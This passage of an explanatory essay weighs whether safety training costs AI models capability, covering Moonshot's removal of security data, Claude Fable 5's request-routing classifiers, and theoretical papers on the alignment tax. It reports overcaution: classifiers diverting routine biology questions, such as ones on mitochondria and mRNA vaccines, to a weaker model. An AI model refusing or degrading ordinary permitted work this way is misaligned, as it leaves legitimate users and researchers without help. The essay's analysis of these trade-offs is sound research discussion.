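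Moonshot intended the 9.5-point fall, so better examples would defeat the purpose of the removal. The fall is also small, since the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3 without the removal and still gained 47.7, or 83% as much. Either the filter missed a lot of security material or most of the skill comes with general programming ability. If the second is true, Moonshot could not have removed much more of the skill without also making the model a worse programmer.

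The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model codes well, but the score doesn't show whether it lost any coding ability, because accounts of the release give no coding score for the version trained on the security material. Honest users lose something in any case, because defenders need much the same skill as attackers to judge whether a flaw is dangerous. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software.

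### Claude Fable 5 and the requests it passed on

Anthropic restricted access instead. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers checked every request and sent some to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists among the redirected requests those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. Vetted users received the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

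Training did not cause this gap, so changing Fable 5's safety examples could not have altered it. Training also did not cause the later gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic says the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines were going to the weaker model within a day of the release. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, because the safeguards cover a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology and drug design.

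The apparent loss on a benchmark depends on how often the classifiers intervene. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, the weaker one answers a share *b*, and a classifier diverts a share *f* of the questions at random, the measured score is

$$(1-f)\,a+f\,b$$

With invented values of 90% for *a*, 60% for *b* and 20% for *f*, the score is 84%, an apparent loss of 6 points. The real effect was large in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers routed those tasks to Opus 4.8. Several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for the same reason, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

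Better examples could train the classifiers to tell a question about mitochondria from a dangerous one, but they would not help a virologist whose question could equally have come from someone planning an attack. To help the virologist, Anthropic would need to know who was asking, as it does with the users it vets for Mythos.

### A theoretical limit that depends on shared requests

Two theoretical papers ask whether some loss is unavoidable even outside such cases. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study a developer who starts with a safe model and trains it on a new skill while trying to keep it safe. This is the reverse of safety tuning, but one of their two cases, training on both kinds of data at once, applies to either order. The developer minimises the loss on the skill's examples plus λ times the loss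 on the safety examples. Chen and colleagues prove that the best solution falls short of a perfect fit to the skill's examples by at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both sets}}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only requests *x* that appear in both sets. *D̂*(*x*) is the request's share of the safety set, *μ̂*(*x*) is the distribution of responses to it in the safety set, and *μ*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) is the distribution in the skill's examples. Suppose one shared request makes up 10% of the safety set, where it is refused 90% of the time, while in the skill's examples it is answered 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.76, so with λ equal to 1 the limit is about 0.18. If the two sets share no requests, the limit is zero and the model can learn both perfectly.

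Training sets for refusing harmful requests and for competition mathematics share no requests, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that training on both would reduce a model's mathematical performance. Any remaining conflict involves requests that get an answer in one set and a refusal in the other, much as in the fireworks example.

The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It limits how large the loss can be but doesn't show that any loss must occur, and the same is true of the paper's other three theorems. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the model can represent the ideal responses. The proof needs a single set of weights that gives the ideal response to every request in both sets. Real models have limited capacity and training usually stops early, so they can still have the side effects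 that the theorem rules out.

In the second case, the developer uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the safe model's weights. The possible loss of safety grows with that distance and with how sharply safety changes near the safe model's weights. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this limit preserved the original training well, but the model learned less of the new skill.

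In those experiments, a set of general instructions called Orca stood in for safety data. The team trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Orca and then on other datasets. As the theorem predicts, the model's shortfall was smallest on computer code, which has little in common with Orca's requests, and larger on general instructions that resemble them. The team measured how well the model fitted each dataset, but did not test whether it refused harmful requests or solved problems.

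*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) later tested a real safety method of the second kind, comparing ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant designed to preserve safety. SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable on all four datasets. Results for Qwen models were mixed, and on one science dataset an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost both safety and accuracy. Ordinary LoRA did better on both measures in that case, so the losses were not due to a fundamental limit.

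### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes the trade-off geometrically. The theory assumes that a model's internal activations contain one direction that represents safety and another that represents a given capability, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the activations by a limited distance *B*. The change in safety Δ<sub>S</sub> is the part of that shift along the safety direction, and the change in capability Δ<sub>C</sub> is the part along the capability direction. The largest possible gain in safety for a given change in capability is

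$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

For one capability, Young defines the tax rate τ as cos²α. The table applies the formula with *B* equal to 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
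| 180° | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

When the angle between the safety and capability gradients is 90°, a model can become as safe as possible without losing capability. At 120°, the largest safety gain lowers capability by half a unit, but the developer can get 87% of that gain while keeping capability unchanged, which is the aim of gradient projection.

The tax rate is flawed because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, although capability rises at 60° and falls at 120°. Young calls angles near 0° the hardest case, in which each gain in safety removes almost as much capability. By the formula, however, safety and capability rise together at 0°, and the trade-off is severe at 180°. Young's description would fit if the safety direction stood for dangerous content that training removes, as in an example about chemistry, where the same knowledge covers useful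 and dangerous reactions.

The theory then splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau=\tau_0+R(d)$$

The first part, τ₀, comes from real overlap between tasks. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require a sense of what the reader believes, and a larger model would not change that. The second part, *R*(*d*), comes from accidental overlap, because a model has to fit many unrelated features into *d* dimensions. If *m* unrelated capabilities point in random directions, this part averages *m*/*d*. With 40 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.01, and doubling the number of dimensions halves it. But if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this part does not shrink in larger models.

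Young ran no experiments. The paper shows that several earlier findings, including the results with LoRA and projection, fit the geometry, but notes that many other theories would fit them too. It treats safety as a single direction in one layer, considers only small changes, and averages over all inputs. The angle between the activations for safety and mathematics might also change during training.

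The closest existing test is probably Cai and colleagues' ranking of attention heads, which depended partly on the angle between two training gradients. The ranking failed when they based it on mathematics problems, which suggests that an angle measured in advance may not reliably predict the performance loss.

### Could alignment improve performance?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable as well as safer. Its main example is human-feedback training, which companies adopted largely because it made their models more useful. The best evidence it cites is the improvement in Anthropic's larger models in 2022. It also cites OpenAI's o1, which improved at both reasoning and resisting attacks. The essay attributes these gains to rewarding each reasoning step instead of only the final answer.

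These examples combine safety with other training. Anthropic's feedback rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and o1 differed from earlier models in more than its safety. A commenter on the essay suspected that training on people's preferences for helpfulness alone would have produced at least as much ability. The writers replied that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than what it refuses. That is true, but it shows the value of all the training combined, not of the safety training in particular.

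Another commenter pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean several things. Alignment work might improve today's models on average, while a safe version of some future system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. Benchmark scores are evidence only about the first claim.

The two views could be tested by training two versions of a large model on the same helpfulness data and adding safety examples to only one. The version with safety examples should do better at mathematics and programming if safety training itself adds ability, and worse, even after careful training, if safety conflicts with those skills. Under Chen and colleagues' theorem, the two versions could do equally well. In the nearest published test, removing the safety examples from Tulu 3's training data left most skills about the same, which gives little support to either a large loss or a large benefit from safety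 training.

The two views also differ on what happens as models grow. Young predicts that accidental overlap will shrink and that any remaining loss will level off at τ₀. If alignment adds ability, the loss should instead become a lasting gain. Lee and colleagues' six Qwen3 models, all trained on SafeChain's examples, provide a rough first test. Leaving aside the doubtful gain at 8 billion parameters, the loss of reasoning accuracy shrank from 5.1 points in the smallest model to 0.5 at 4 billion, then rose to about 3 points at 14 and 32 billion. The models may have changed by different amounts during training, so a proper test would have to compare them at the same gain in safety.
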